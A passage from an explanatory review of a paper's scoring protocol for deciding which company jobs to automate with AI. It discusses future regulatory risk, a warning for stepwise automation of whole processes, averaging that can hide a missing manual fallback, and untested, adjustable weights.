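An ordinary calculation of savings would have favored automating all four. The protocol also accounts for future risk. A job with a regulatory score of 0.62 passes today, but the paper assumes that this risk grows by 0.05 a year, reaching 0.77 in three years. The company would automate the job now and commit to reconsidering it then.

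The protocol is also meant to catch companies that automate a whole process one harmless step at a time. It adds up the working time of the automated steps and gives a warning if they make up at least 80% of the total. In a loan process with five steps, automating everything triggers the warning. If regulations require a human in the underwriting step, the warning disappears, even though the other four steps still account for 80% of the time. This is too lenient, because the underwriter may approve everything.

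Averaging can also hide serious weaknesses. In one of the paper's examples, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback scores 0.61 for resilience, so it passes that question. Under Shelby's fallback doctrine, the company shouldn't hand the same job over to AI. A job that scored 0.69 for both knowledge and resilience, and zero for the rest, would average only 0.38, and the protocol would automate it. A company worried about rare disasters should probably treat a missing fallback as an automatic failure, whatever the average.

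Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and thresholds come from the lab's own experts and that they have no results yet from testing the protocol against past decisions. Two analysts might score the same job differently, and nobody has measured how often this happens. A company could also adjust the settings until the protocol allowed a cut it had already decided to make. The paper's main protection is a dated record of every change and who approved it, which would help an inspector after a failure but might not prevent one.
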